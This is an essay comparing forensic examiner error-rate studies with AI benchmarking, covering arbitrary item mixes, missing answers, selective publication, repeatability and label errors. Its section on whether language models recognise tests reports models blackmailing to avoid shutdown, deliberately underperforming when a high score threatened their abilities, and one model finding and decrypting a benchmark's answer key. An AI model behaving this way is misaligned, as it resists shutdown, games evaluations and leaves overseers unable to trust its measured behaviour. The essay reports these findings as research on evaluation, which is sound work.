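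The guns were a convenient sample too. Most of the FBI/Ames pistols were new, and the researchers fired each new one 30 or 60 times to stabilise its marks before collecting samples. The only used guns were four Berettas of unknown history, which served in different-source comparisons. This weakens the earlier argument that the study's difficult guns make its error rates an upper bound for casework. Casework can be harder in other respects, because bullets and cartridge cases from crime scenes may be corroded, trodden on or deformed by impact, as Monson and colleagues themselves note.

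### An average over an arbitrary mix

The 2024 bullet study varied the guns, the ammunition and the amount of damage. Examiners excluded all but three of the pairs in which the bullets differed in calibre. All the false identifications involved bullets of the same calibre, with the same number and width of grooves. Almost all the false exclusions involved two questioned bullets fired from the same gun, one with a full metal jacket and the other a hollow-point.

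The researchers could have raised or lowered the false negative rate just by changing the number of pairs with mixed ammunition. The Bullet Black Box Working Group describes any overall rate from the study as an average over "an arbitrary mix" of guns, ammunition and damage. The group would have expected far more correct conclusions if all the bullets had been one full-metal-jacket brand fired from Ruger P95D pistols than if the same ammunition had been fired from Glock 17s. The study was too small to give a precise rate for any one combination of gun and ammunition.

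The same arithmetic applies to an AI system. Suppose system A makes errors on 1 percent of easy items and 11 percent of hard ones. If *h* is the share of hard items, its overall error rate is

11*h* + 1(1 − *h*) percent

which is 2 percent when a tenth of the items are hard and 4 percent when three tenths are. The error rate has doubled, although the system hasn't changed. System B, by contrast, makes errors on 2 percent of easy items and 5 percent of hard ones.

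| Share of hard items | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

A is better than B only when fewer than one item in seven is hard. A buyer who knows only the overall rates from a test with 10 percent hard items would choose A, even if half of the buyer's own items were hard.

Testers can avoid this by publishing a separate rate for each kind of item, which users can then weight by their own mix of items. The test needs enough items of each kind for these rates to be precise. In a test of 1,000 items with 100 hard ones, A's error rate on hard items would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The categories also have to reflect what makes an item hard. If the testers in the bullet study recorded the gun but not the ammunition, users could not correct the study's false negative rate by reweighting.

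### Questions chosen because they are easy to mark

Makers of AI benchmarks often choose questions that are easy to obtain or that software can grade. Exam questions and bugs in public software with known fixes meet both conditions. These may be sensible choices for comparing models, but they are not sampled from the work that a particular user wants done.

Each question in SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier, has a single indisputable answer. Wei, Karina, Chung and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* that they collected the questions adversarially against GPT-4's responses, favouring ones it tended to get wrong. The FBI did something similar when it searched its database for the most confusing fingerprints. So o4-mini's false answers to 77 percent of SimpleQA questions don't show that it is wrong about three quarters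 of the facts people ask about. The selection may also favour some models over others, since the questions are likely to be hardest for GPT-4 and any model with the same gaps in its knowledge.

Tests that are easy to mark can also make a system look better than it is. SWE-bench Verified counts a fault in a software project as repaired if the model's code passes a set of automatic tests, which is easier to check than whether the project's maintainers would accept the code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that maintainers of some of these projects would have rejected roughly half of the passing repairs they reviewed. The models couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so this doesn't show that they were incapable of producing acceptable repairs.

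### Answers that never came back

Khan and Carriquiry distinguish two kinds of missing answers: unit nonresponse, where someone enrols but answers nothing, and item nonresponse, where someone answers only some of the assigned items. If the missing answers would have been wrong as often as the rest, the error rate is still about right, but less precise. If people tend to skip the items they would have got wrong, the published rate is too low.

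The palm-print study enrolled 328 examiners and assigned each of them 22 different-source pairs, but only 185 made a decision on any of these pairs. Those 185 made 2,560 of a possible 4,070 decisions, so 37 percent of their decisions were missing. Across all 328 examiners, about 65 percent were missing. Both percentages count "no value" answers as missing and inconclusives as present.

Some evidence suggests that the losses weren't random. Khan and Carriquiry looked at 197 examiners, 49 of whom left more than half of their items blank. Foreign examiners made up 19 percent of the 197 but 29 percent of the 49, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories also left more blank. The study had linked both groups with more errors. But two other characteristics linked with errors, not having finished a formal training programme and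 not being an active examiner, had no visible relationship with blank answers. The comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show that the individuals who made the errors left more blank.

Khan and Carriquiry also point out that examiners answered 910 items they rated very easy and only 545 they rated very difficult. The researchers declined to release how many of each kind they had assigned, so readers can't tell whether examiners skipped the difficult ones.

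Khan and Carriquiry estimate that about 35 percent of the bullet comparisons in the FBI/Ames study were missing, counting all rounds and assuming that each of the 173 examiners should have completed six packets. The loss was smaller in the first round, which supplied the published error rates. Two packets per examiner in that round would have contained 5,190 bullet sets, about 3,460 of them different-source. The study reports 2,842 usable answers on the different-source sets, so about 17.9 percent were missing.

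To show what this could do to an error rate, they simulated 173 examiners with 20 different-source items each. They gave 163 examiners error rates below 0.7 percent and the other ten rates between 55 and 60 percent. Then they removed 17.9 percent of the answers, varying the chance that a wrong answer would be removed. When that chance was 87 percent, the remaining data resembled the real study's, with 20 false positives and an error rate of 0.7 percent, but the rate in the complete data was 3.6 percent.

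The simulation shows that a low published error rate is compatible with a much higher true one. Khan and Carriquiry say plainly that it isn't an estimate of the true rate, and its scenario is unlikely. About 105 of the 618 missing answers, or 17 percent, would have to be false positives, which is about 24 times the rate among the answers that came back. The ten bad examiners in the simulation are also far worse than any real participant. The worst real participant made false identifications on 4 of 18 different-source bullet sets, or 22 percent.

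The FBI researchers released the first-round answers while Khan and Carriquiry's article was under review, and these don't fit the simulation either. Each examiner had completed either everything or exactly half, which suggests that examiners failed to return whole packets rather than skipping hard items within them. All the false positives came from examiners who had completed everything, the opposite of what one would expect if the error-prone examiners had dropped out. The released data still leave out the unanswered items, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.6 percent, if none of the 618 missing answers was a false positive, to 18 percent, if all of them were.

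Monson and colleagues report a probability of 0.309 from a statistical test and conclude that examiners who withdrew were about as accurate as those who stayed. The test compares 0 false positives and 6 false negatives among examiners who did half the work with 10 and 27 among those who did all of it. (The 10 is apparently a count of examiners, because there were 20 false positives.) This tests whether the balance between the two kinds of error differed. It doesn't measure accuracy, because two groups could have the same balance even if one made ten times as many errors.

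### Results that developers don't publish

Missing results can distort AI tests much more than forensic studies. An AI developer usually sees the score before deciding whether to publish it, whereas an examiner who drops out of a study doesn't know which of their answers were wrong.

The 27 versions that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena, described earlier, are the best-known example. Singh and colleagues also showed that a developer can gain from such testing without improving anything. They submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings 17 points apart. With that gap, the higher-rated copy would be expected to win about 52 percent of contests between the two, although the true figure for identical models must be 50. A developer who could quietly withdraw the lower-rated copy would keep the higher rating.

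The site's operators replied that any developer may test several versions, and that a published model keeps collecting new votes, so any advantage from a lucky start soon fades. The second point addresses the problem of luck well, because the new votes amount to a fresh test. But new votes don't help if the version on the leaderboard is not the one people can use. Meta's second-ranked entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. Meta's public version ranked 32nd when the site later added it.

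Developers can also choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of scoring higher on any of 20 benchmarks. Each will lead on about ten. If one developer publishes only the results where its model leads, the model will appear to win every comparison. All the published scores would be accurate, and a reader could not detect the problem without knowing about the omitted benchmarks.

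Khan and Carriquiry ask forensic researchers to release a list of everything they assigned to each examiner, including the items the examiner didn't answer. That remedy would work here too. A developer would list the versions, benchmarks and settings it was trying before it knew the results. PCAST's condition that researchers fix their analysis in advance has the same purpose. An outside tester who runs every model on the same benchmarks removes most of the developer's choice, as long as the developer can't have an unfavourable result withdrawn.

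### Fake cases in a real laboratory

Monson and colleagues told examiners about the test because American rules on human research required informed consent. They also feared that disguised test items might get mixed up with real evidence. They accept that knowing about the test might make examiners more careful, but examiners might also take less care when nobody's liberty is at stake.

The Houston Forensic Science Center disguises its blind tests as real cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality division makes up a case. The staff invent a name, choose a real street address in Houston and obtain a genuine police case number. For a fingerprint case, a volunteer from the laboratory leaves prints on a smooth surface, and someone lifts them with powder and tape onto a police card.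 The volunteers' reference prints are in the local police database under false names.

Between 2015 and 2018, the division submitted 973 test samples in six disciplines, and analysts recognised 51 of them as tests. The director encourages analysts to speak up when they spot one. According to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (March 2026), anyone who correctly identifies a test gets a gift card, and anyone who mistakes a real case for a test owes the director a dollar.

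In the fingerprint programme, examiners received 376 prints in 144 made-up cases. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* reports no false positives, but examiners found no match for 41 percent of the prints, although the person who had left them was in the database. The false negative rates in the two FBI studies were much lower, at 5 to 7.5 percent, but examiners in those studies received the right print to compare. In Houston, a computer search had to find it first, and it put the right person among the top ten candidates only 41.7 percent of the time. CSAFE found that examiners missed the match only twice when the right person was on the candidate list.

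The 41 percent therefore mostly measures the search system. Houston rates a case as satisfactory if the right person wasn't on the list, while the researchers counted the same outcome as a false negative. Both are reasonable, because the laboratory wants to know whether its examiner made a mistake, while a burglary victim would care how often the whole process misses a burglar whose prints are on file.

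The results also depended heavily on the quality of the prints, which the researchers scored with software.

| Quality score | Prints | Correct | Match missed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 65 | 133 | 68% | 28% | 5% |
| 45 to 65 | 114 | 54% | 43% | 3% |
| Below 45 | 126 | 31% | 52% | 17% |

A blind test's result still depends on an arbitrary mix of clear and poor prints. The same laboratory would have been right 68 percent of the time with only clear prints and 31 percent of the time with only poor ones.

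The absence of false positives is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. If the 376 prints were independent, the true rate could still be 0.8 percent. They probably weren't, since the laboratory initially had permission to enter only five people's reference prints in the database. *Blind testing in firearms* also reports no false identifications in the firearms programme's 143 different-source comparisons. Two examiners had to agree on each conclusion, and they judged 106 of the comparisons inconclusive. With no errors in the remaining 37, the true error rate among definite answers could still be nearly 8 percent. Both samples are too small to show whether the open studies have underestimated false identifications.

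### What Houston's examiners did when they spotted a test

The Houston programme also provides some evidence on whether firearms examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. People's tendency to change their behaviour when watched is called the Hawthorne effect. In *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's director, analysed the cases in which examiners had recognised the disguised tests. Undark reports that three of the 11 examiners had recognised test items and were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they did.

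If that increase is relative, an inconclusive rate of 40 percent would rise to 57 percent, and the usual false positive rate would fall by more than a quarter even if the share of wrong answers among definite conclusions stayed the same. The psychologist Itiel Dror wrote that the finding "refutes the validity of the entire enterprise" of black-box studies as researchers have run them.

That goes too far, because three examiners in one laboratory are a very small sample, and nobody decided at random who would recognise which test. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old for the supposed crime. Items that seem odd may also be harder to compare, and an examiner who is quick to suspect a test may be cautious in general. Either would produce more inconclusives even if recognising a test did not change how examiners behave. Other researchers and practitioners have raised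 objections, and in March 2026 the journal's editor said the journal was investigating concerns about the paper. The laboratory's director, Peter Stout, who took part in the analysis, thinks something does change when examiners know they are being tested, but warns that the result may not hold for the roughly 900 firearms examiners nationwide.

Hundl and colleagues also cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones. A better experiment for firearms would tell a random half of the examiners that an item is a test and compare their answers with the other half's. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that Houston built its programme without a substantial budget increase, but that small laboratories without a quality division would find it hard to copy.

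### Do language models recognise tests?

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real conversation 83 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

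Models also sometimes write, without being asked, that they suspect a test. In the system card, or report, published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic says the model did this in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated set of behavioural tests. The two percentages measure different things, because a model may recognise a test when asked but not otherwise consider the possibility, or may suspect a test without writing it down.

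Recognition doesn't distort an error rate unless the model also answers differently. Suppose a model suspects a test on a share *q* of test items and a share *r* of real items. Let *s* be its error rate when it suspects a test and *n* its error rate when it doesn't. If the items are otherwise equally hard, then

error rate in real use − error rate in the test = (*q* − *r*)(*n* − *s*)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80 percent of test cases and 25 percent of real ones, and its error rate is 6 percent when it suspects a test and 10 percent when it doesn't. Its overall error rate is then 6.8 percent in the test and 9.0 percent in real use. There is no gap if suspicion doesn't change the model's answers, however good it is at recognising tests. There is also no gap if it suspects real users as often as it suspects testers.

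Most of the evidence that *n* and *s* differ comes from tests of misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models in an invented company where they could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was a test. As in Houston, nobody assigned the suspicion at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence of cause and effect because researchers weakened the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test, and in some cases it then misbehaved more often.

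This doesn't necessarily hold for sorting email or marking exam answers. A model can look better behaved by refraining from blackmail during a test, but on a spam test the answer that looks best is the correct label, which it should give anyway. A model might still answer differently if given an incentive. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave models multiplication problems along with a document about the consequences of a high score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right when the document gave it a reason to do well, but 34 percent when the document said that a score above 50 percent would lead to the removal of its arithmetic abilities. That is a large effect on a plain task, but the researchers supplied the incentive, which ordinary benchmarks don't.

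For ordinary tests, a change in willingness to guess seems more likely. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63 to 1.5 percent. A model that recognised a benchmark and knew how it was scored might start guessing without being told. Examiners in Houston reportedly became more cautious, but the model would be guessing more because its scoring rule is the opposite of theirs. The experiment tested only an explicit instruction, so it doesn't show that models change their behaviour when they merely suspect a test.

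A model with internet access can also cheat if it recognizes that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp Performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of 1,266 hard questions that require web searches. On two of them, the model concluded that it was probably taking a test, worked out which one, then found and decrypted the answer key. Two questions barely affect the score, but recognizing the test clearly changed the model's answers to plain factual questions.

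A tester can measure separately whether a model recognises a test and whether it behaves differently in one. The tester could give the model the same 1,000 emails twice, once laid out like a benchmark and once as they would arrive in a working mailbox, and use separate copies of the model to identify which version looks like a test. If the copies identify the benchmark version but the labels and abstentions are the same in both, recognition isn't distorting the result. If the labels differ, the tester still has to rule out that the layout made the emails easier or harder to read.

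Many classification systems allow a simpler solution that forensic laboratories can't use, because the laboratories don't know the true answers in their real cases. A company can let its spam filter work as usual, then draw a random sample of the sorted messages and have people label them. The filter can't have detected the test, because the sample was drawn after it sorted the messages, and the sample has the same mix of easy and hard items as the company's mail. The labels will contain some mistakes, and the company needs its users' permission to read their messages. Rare errors also require large samples. If one legitimate message in 1,000 goes to the spam folder, a random sample of 3,000 legitimate messages would contain only about three such errors.

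## How examiners and AI systems differ as subjects of a test

A company that labels a random sample of its own mail learns the error rate of the one filter it uses. A forensic black-box study averages over dozens or hundreds of examiners, but a defendant's case depends on one examiner, or two if a colleague checks the work.

### Whose error rate is it?

Five of the 218 examiners in the 2014 Ames study made 20 of its 22 false positives. Each examiner had ten different-source sets, and these five were wrong on about 40 percent of theirs.

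| 2014 Ames study | Different-source answers | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examiners | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| The other 213 | 2,128 | 2 | 0.09% |
| Everyone | 2,178 | 22 | 1.0% |

The 1 percent average is roughly ten times too high for most participants and forty times too low for the worst five. Choosing those five after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but luck can't explain it. If all 218 participants had the same 1 percent rate, there would be about a 1 in 2,000 chance of anyone making four or more false positives in ten comparisons, and at least one of the five did. Baldwin and colleagues warned that their 1 percent is not the chance that a particular examiner will err, and urged laboratories to set up checks that find such errors.

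Errors were less concentrated in the FBI/Ames study than in the 2022 fingerprint study, where one participant made most of the false identifications. Without that participant, the fingerprint study's false identification rate would have been less than half as high. In the first round of the FBI/Ames study, Chumbley and colleagues counted 112 false identifications and false eliminations. The six most error-prone examiners made 33 of them, and the 13 most error-prone made 54.

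The precision of a forensic study therefore depends on the number of examiners as well as the number of guns or prints. Suppose that 2.3 percent of all firearms examiners were as error-prone as the five. A study with 49 participants, the size of the 2024 bullet study, would have about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. Its measured error rate would then be near 0.1 percent, even though the profession's true average was 1 percent.

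Such a study also cannot show that an individual examiner's error rate is low. An examiner with no false positives in ten comparisons could still have a true false-positive rate of 26 percent. Cuellar and colleagues conclude that the error rates of firearms examiners are unknown, both for the profession and for individuals, and their conclusion about individuals is hard to dispute.

An AI test usually has one subject, a particular version of a model with particular instructions and settings. Everyone who uses that version with the same setup is using the system that was tested, so the result can't be skewed by who volunteered, as it can in a study of examiners. Running 10,000 items may take an afternoon, and no errors in 10,000 independent items would put the upper confidence limit on the error rate at 0.03 percent. But the result applies only to that version and setup, and is as poor a guide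 to AI systems in general as a study of one examiner would be to the profession.

Copying also changes who is affected by errors. Suppose 1,000 pupils in different schools give a correct answer in the same unusual wording, and 1 percent of human markers would reject it. About ten pupils lose the mark. If one model marks every paper and wrongly rejects 1 percent of unusual wordings, it will also reject ten answers in 1,000 on average, but for any one wording it will reject either all the pupils' answers or none. A pupil who appeals to another copy of the model will probably get the same result. An error repeated this often is easier to notice, and the developer can correct it everywhere at once. An examiner who wrongly identifies four guns in ten endangers fewer people, but the laboratory may take years to find out.

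### Would the examiner give the same answer again?

Repeatability is how often an examiner reaches the same conclusion when judging the same item again. Reproducibility is how often a different examiner reaches the same conclusion about that item. Neither guarantees accuracy, since examiners can be consistently wrong.

Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, used the later rounds of the FBI/Ames study to measure how often examiners repeated their own conclusions and how often they agreed with each other. The researchers sent 105 examiners packets the examiners had already judged, without telling them so and with at least one other mailing in between. The examiners chose the same one of five conclusions both times for 78.3 percent of same-source pairs and 64.5 percent of different-source pairs. Two different examiners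 agreed on 67.3 percent of same-source pairs and 36.5 percent of different-source pairs.

Many of these disagreements are between neighbouring grades of inconclusive. Dorfman and Valliant give the figures for bullets with and without the grades in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*.

| Bullets: how often two judgements agree | Same examiner | Different examiners |
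|---|---|---|
| Same-source, grades kept apart | 79% | 68% |
| Same-source, grades merged | 83% | 72% |
| Different-source, grades kept apart | 65% | 31% |
| Different-source, grades merged | 84% | 55% |

Merging the grades more than halves the rate at which examiners disagree with themselves on different-source pairs. Different examiners still disagree on 45 percent of those pairs, which fits the earlier finding that examiners differ widely in when they eliminate a gun.

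Retested examiners repeated few of their false identifications. They had made 19 on different-source bullets the first time. When they saw the same bullets again, they repeated two, called 11 inconclusive and eliminated six. They also made seven new false identifications. These errors look more like lapses or borderline calls than consistent mistakes about particular bullets.

Whether such figures are good enough is disputed. The study's original report called repeatability high because examiners agreed with themselves more often than chance would predict. The chance figure, or expected agreement, is what one would get if the second answer had nothing to do with the first but each conclusion came up as often as before. For all the answers on different-source bullets taken together, it is 28 percent. Dorfman and Valliant object that beating chance is a very low bar, and use Cohen's kappa instead:

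kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With 64.7 percent observed, kappa is 0.51. They would want at least 0.8 for evidence that can send someone to prison.

The criticism about the low bar is right, but kappa is a poor measure here because every pair in the calculation is different-source. If an examiner judged such pairs twice, each time correctly eliminating 95 percent and answering "inconclusive" on a random 5 percent, the two sets of answers would agree 90.5 percent of the time. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa would be zero, even though most laboratories would be glad to have this examiner. The plain percentages in the table seem more informative.

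Fingerprint examiners were more consistent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 participants from the 2011 study after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89 percent of their identifications and 90 percent of their exclusions. They repeated 69 percent of the identifications they had rated difficult.

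Much of the variation between these examiners also appeared when one examiner judged the same prints twice. On different-source pairs, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70 percent as often as they disagreed with one another. The time between the two judgments made little difference. Examiners changed their minds about whether a latent was good enough for an identification 8 percent of the time when they saw it again within days, and 10 percent of the time after seven months. Ulery and colleagues think much of the inconsistency comes from forcing borderline prints into a few categories.

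In firearms tests, examiners may receive different evidence. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a proficiency test in which one laboratory received two sets of bullets fired from the same guns. Only one set had marks good enough for definite conclusions. Two examiners who disagree on such a test may both be right about the bullets they examined. The FBI/Ames researchers avoided this problem by sending the same packets out again.

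### Runs, prompts and versions

An AI tester can submit the same file twice, but a language model may still answer differently because it normally picks each word partly at random. The replies can vary even with that randomness switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab switched it off, sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, and got 80 different replies. The replies varied because the server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic. After they rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 replies were identical.

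The replies first diverged over whether to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" or "New York City", and both are true. So testers should measure the repeatability of conclusions rather than wording, and should compare results on individual items as well as totals. If a model gets each of 100 questions right 70 percent of the time, its total will be close to 70 on every run, but its result on a given question, right or wrong, will be the same in two runs only 58 percent of the time.

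The wording of the instructions can have a similar hidden effect. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models difficult science questions many times, sometimes politely and sometimes as an order. On some questions, the share of right answers differed by tens of percentage points between the two wordings. These differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

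Some reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how the answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation disappeared when the answers were marked by another language model for meaning, rather than by software that looked for an exact format. Marking can't explain cases where the instruction shifts the threshold between two conclusions, as the strict and lenient instructions did in the study of medical notes described earlier.

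A report of a language model's error rate should therefore state the prompt used. A tester who doesn't know which prompt people will use could write 20 reasonable ones and report the spread of error rates. This would be roughly like testing several examiners, although all 20 results would share the weaknesses of one model.

AI versions change too, sometimes for all users on the same day. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou at first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98 to 2 percent in three months. But all the test numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime and found that accuracy had risen. The older version had nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one nearly always "not prime", and neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. In a revised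 test with both kinds of number, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent. A forensic study with only same-source pairs would have the same flaw, because an examiner who answered "identification" every time would get a perfect score.

A newer version can also answer more questions without improving its net score, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on the factual test described earlier. People who rely on a published error rate should check that it was measured on the version they use, and keep using that version if the developer allows it.

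### What a second opinion catches

A second examiner is the usual safeguard against a colleague's mistakes. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* estimated how well this would have worked in the 2011 study if the check had been blind, with the second examiner unaware of the first one's conclusion. About 23 examiners received each pair, so the researchers could see how the others had judged the six pairs that led to false positives. Ulery and colleagues reported that the others gave 116 exclusions, 27 inconclusives and no identifications, which means a blind check would have caught all six errors.

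Six errors on six pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion. Several examiners can misjudge the same pair, but such pairs may be rare enough to be missing from a study with 224 different-source pairs. In the Madrid case, two more FBI specialists and a court-appointed expert agreed with the false identification of Brandon Mayfield, though their checks were not blind because they knew the first examiner's conclusion.

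Blind checking would catch fewer false exclusions, because some same-source pairs mislead many examiners. On one pair with a badly distorted reference print, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded. The false exclusion rate across all same-source pairs in the study was 5.3 percent, counting "no value" answers in the denominator. If all pairs were equally misleading, two examiners would both wrongly exclude 0.053², or about 0.3 percent, of them. The researchers estimated 0.85 percent from the data, about three times as high. A second examiner would still have caught about 84 percent of the false exclusions.

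A colleague is a better check on an examiner's decision than the examiner's own second look. Examiners in the retest repeated 30 percent of their false exclusions, while Ulery and colleagues estimate that another examiner would have repeated 19 percent. Some examiners make this error far more often than others, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be less prone to it than the examiner who made it.

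Different models often make the same errors, which limits how well one can check another. A different model should still be a better check than a second run of the same model, which resembles an examiner's second look at their own work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

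Suppose two models each get 5 percent of four-option questions wrong, and a tester accepts an answer when both agree. If their errors are independent, they will give the same wrong answer on 0.05 × 0.05 × 1/3, or 0.08 percent, of the questions. Now suppose the second model is also wrong on 40 percent of the questions the first gets wrong (an assumed figure), and chooses the same wrong option 60 percent of those times. The tester will accept a wrong answer on 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 1.2 percent, of the questions, 14 times as many. The check still removes three quarters of the first model's errors, but someone who assumed independence would expect it to remove 98 percent. When only two answers are possible, such as "spam" and "not spam", two models that are both wrong always agree.

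Shared errors also affect marking. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as they improved. A judge normally sees the answer it is checking, like an examiner who knows the first examiner's conclusion. A tester can make the check blind by having a second model answer the question without seeing the first answer, then comparing the two.

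Some of this agreement may not be error. When two strong models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong.

### When the answer key is wrong

Forensic researchers know the true answers because they make the samples themselves, so they can trace mistakes such as the misnamed file in the 2022 fingerprint study. When an examiner in the FBI/Ames study gave a wrong answer, staff rescanned the items' barcodes to confirm which gun had fired them.

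Some AI tests have answers of this kind. A program can generate arithmetic problems along with their solutions, and a photographer knows who sat for a portrait. Many other tests depend on people's labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to find suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 percent in ImageNet's validation set. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had experts re-examine thousands of MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They estimated that 6.5 percent contained an error, such as a wrong answer key or an unclear question. The rate was 57 percent among the virology questions they checked.

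Label errors distort the measured error rate most when a system is very accurate. Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 1 percent of 10,000 emails, and 3 percent of the labels are wrong, independently of the filter's mistakes.

| | Label right (9,700) | Label wrong (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter right | 9,603 counted as right | 297 counted as errors |
| Filter wrong | 97 counted as errors | 3 counted as right |

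The test reports 394 errors, or 3.9 percent, and three quarters of them are mistakes in the labels. In general, if *e* is the true error rate and *l* the share of wrong labels, a test with two possible conclusions reports an error rate of

*e* + *l* − 2*el*

A filter with a true error rate of 2 percent would score 4.9 percent. It makes twice as many mistakes as the first filter, but its measured error rate is only about a quarter higher. A perfect filter would score 3 percent, and a filter that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes could score even lower.

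A tester who knew *l* exactly could solve the formula for *e*. But if *l* could be anywhere from 2 to 4 percent, a measured rate of 3.9 percent is compatible with a true rate from zero to 2 percent. Relabelling the disputed emails works better, and there are only 394 of them, but it misses the three emails that the filter and the label both get wrong. There would be more of these shared errors if the filter had been trained on labels from the same people, so the tester should also recheck a random sample of the emails on which filter and label agree.

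### Examiners and programs on the same comparisons

People and programs can take the same test when the true answers are certain, but their answers come in different forms. A matching program usually gives each pair a similarity score, while an examiner chooses one of a few conclusions.

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* by asking people for a score too. Participants rated 20 difficult pairs of photographs from −3 (certain they showed different people) to +3 (certain they showed the same person). The researchers calculated how often a same-person pair got a higher score than a different-person pair, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure and perfect ranking gives 1.

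The median was 0.93 for forensic face examiners and 0.68 for students. An algorithm from 2015 did no better than the students, but the best one from 2017 reached 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's rescaled scores was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings, presumably because the examiner and the algorithm tended to err on different pairs.

*Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* (Parde, Strehle and colleagues, 2023) gave a later algorithm a harder test, which included photographs of identical twins taken from different angles. In all but one condition, the algorithm did at least as well as every one of the 87 human participants, who were not trained examiners.

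Combining people's judgements with an algorithm's seems to work better when the two are made separately, as in the work of Phillips and colleagues, than when people see the algorithm's answer first. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023), seeing the system's answer made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often accepted its errors, even on face pairs that most people get right unaided.

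In *Firearm Examination*, Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2021) gave 73 examiners and a computer program the same 48 comparisons of cartridge-case marks. The program identified at least 94 percent of the same-source pairs and rejected at least 92 percent of the different-source pairs. The examiners' definite answers were right at least 95 percent of the time on same-source pairs and at least 86 percent on different-source pairs. The examiners were reluctant to decide difficult comparisons, though they were mostly right when they did. Their ratings of how strongly the marks supported a conclusion had little relation to the program's scores, so here too a program might be a more useful second opinion than another examiner.

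Someone has to choose a cutoff to turn a score into a decision. One well-known program divides the surface of a cartridge case into small cells and counts how many match another case in consistent positions. Its developers proposed declaring a match between two cases when six or more cells match. To answer as examiners do, a program also needs a lower cutoff, with scores between the two treated as inconclusive, as in Dorfman and Valliant's example.

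The choice of cutoffs matters because some guns leave much clearer marks than others. *Automatically matching topographical measurements of cartridge cases using a record linkage framework* (2020) tested a program on more than 1,100 images and found far better results for some combinations of gun and ammunition than for others. A cutoff that works for one model of pistol may be too low for another. The paper recommends a much fuller comparison with examiners, who may struggle with the same combinations.

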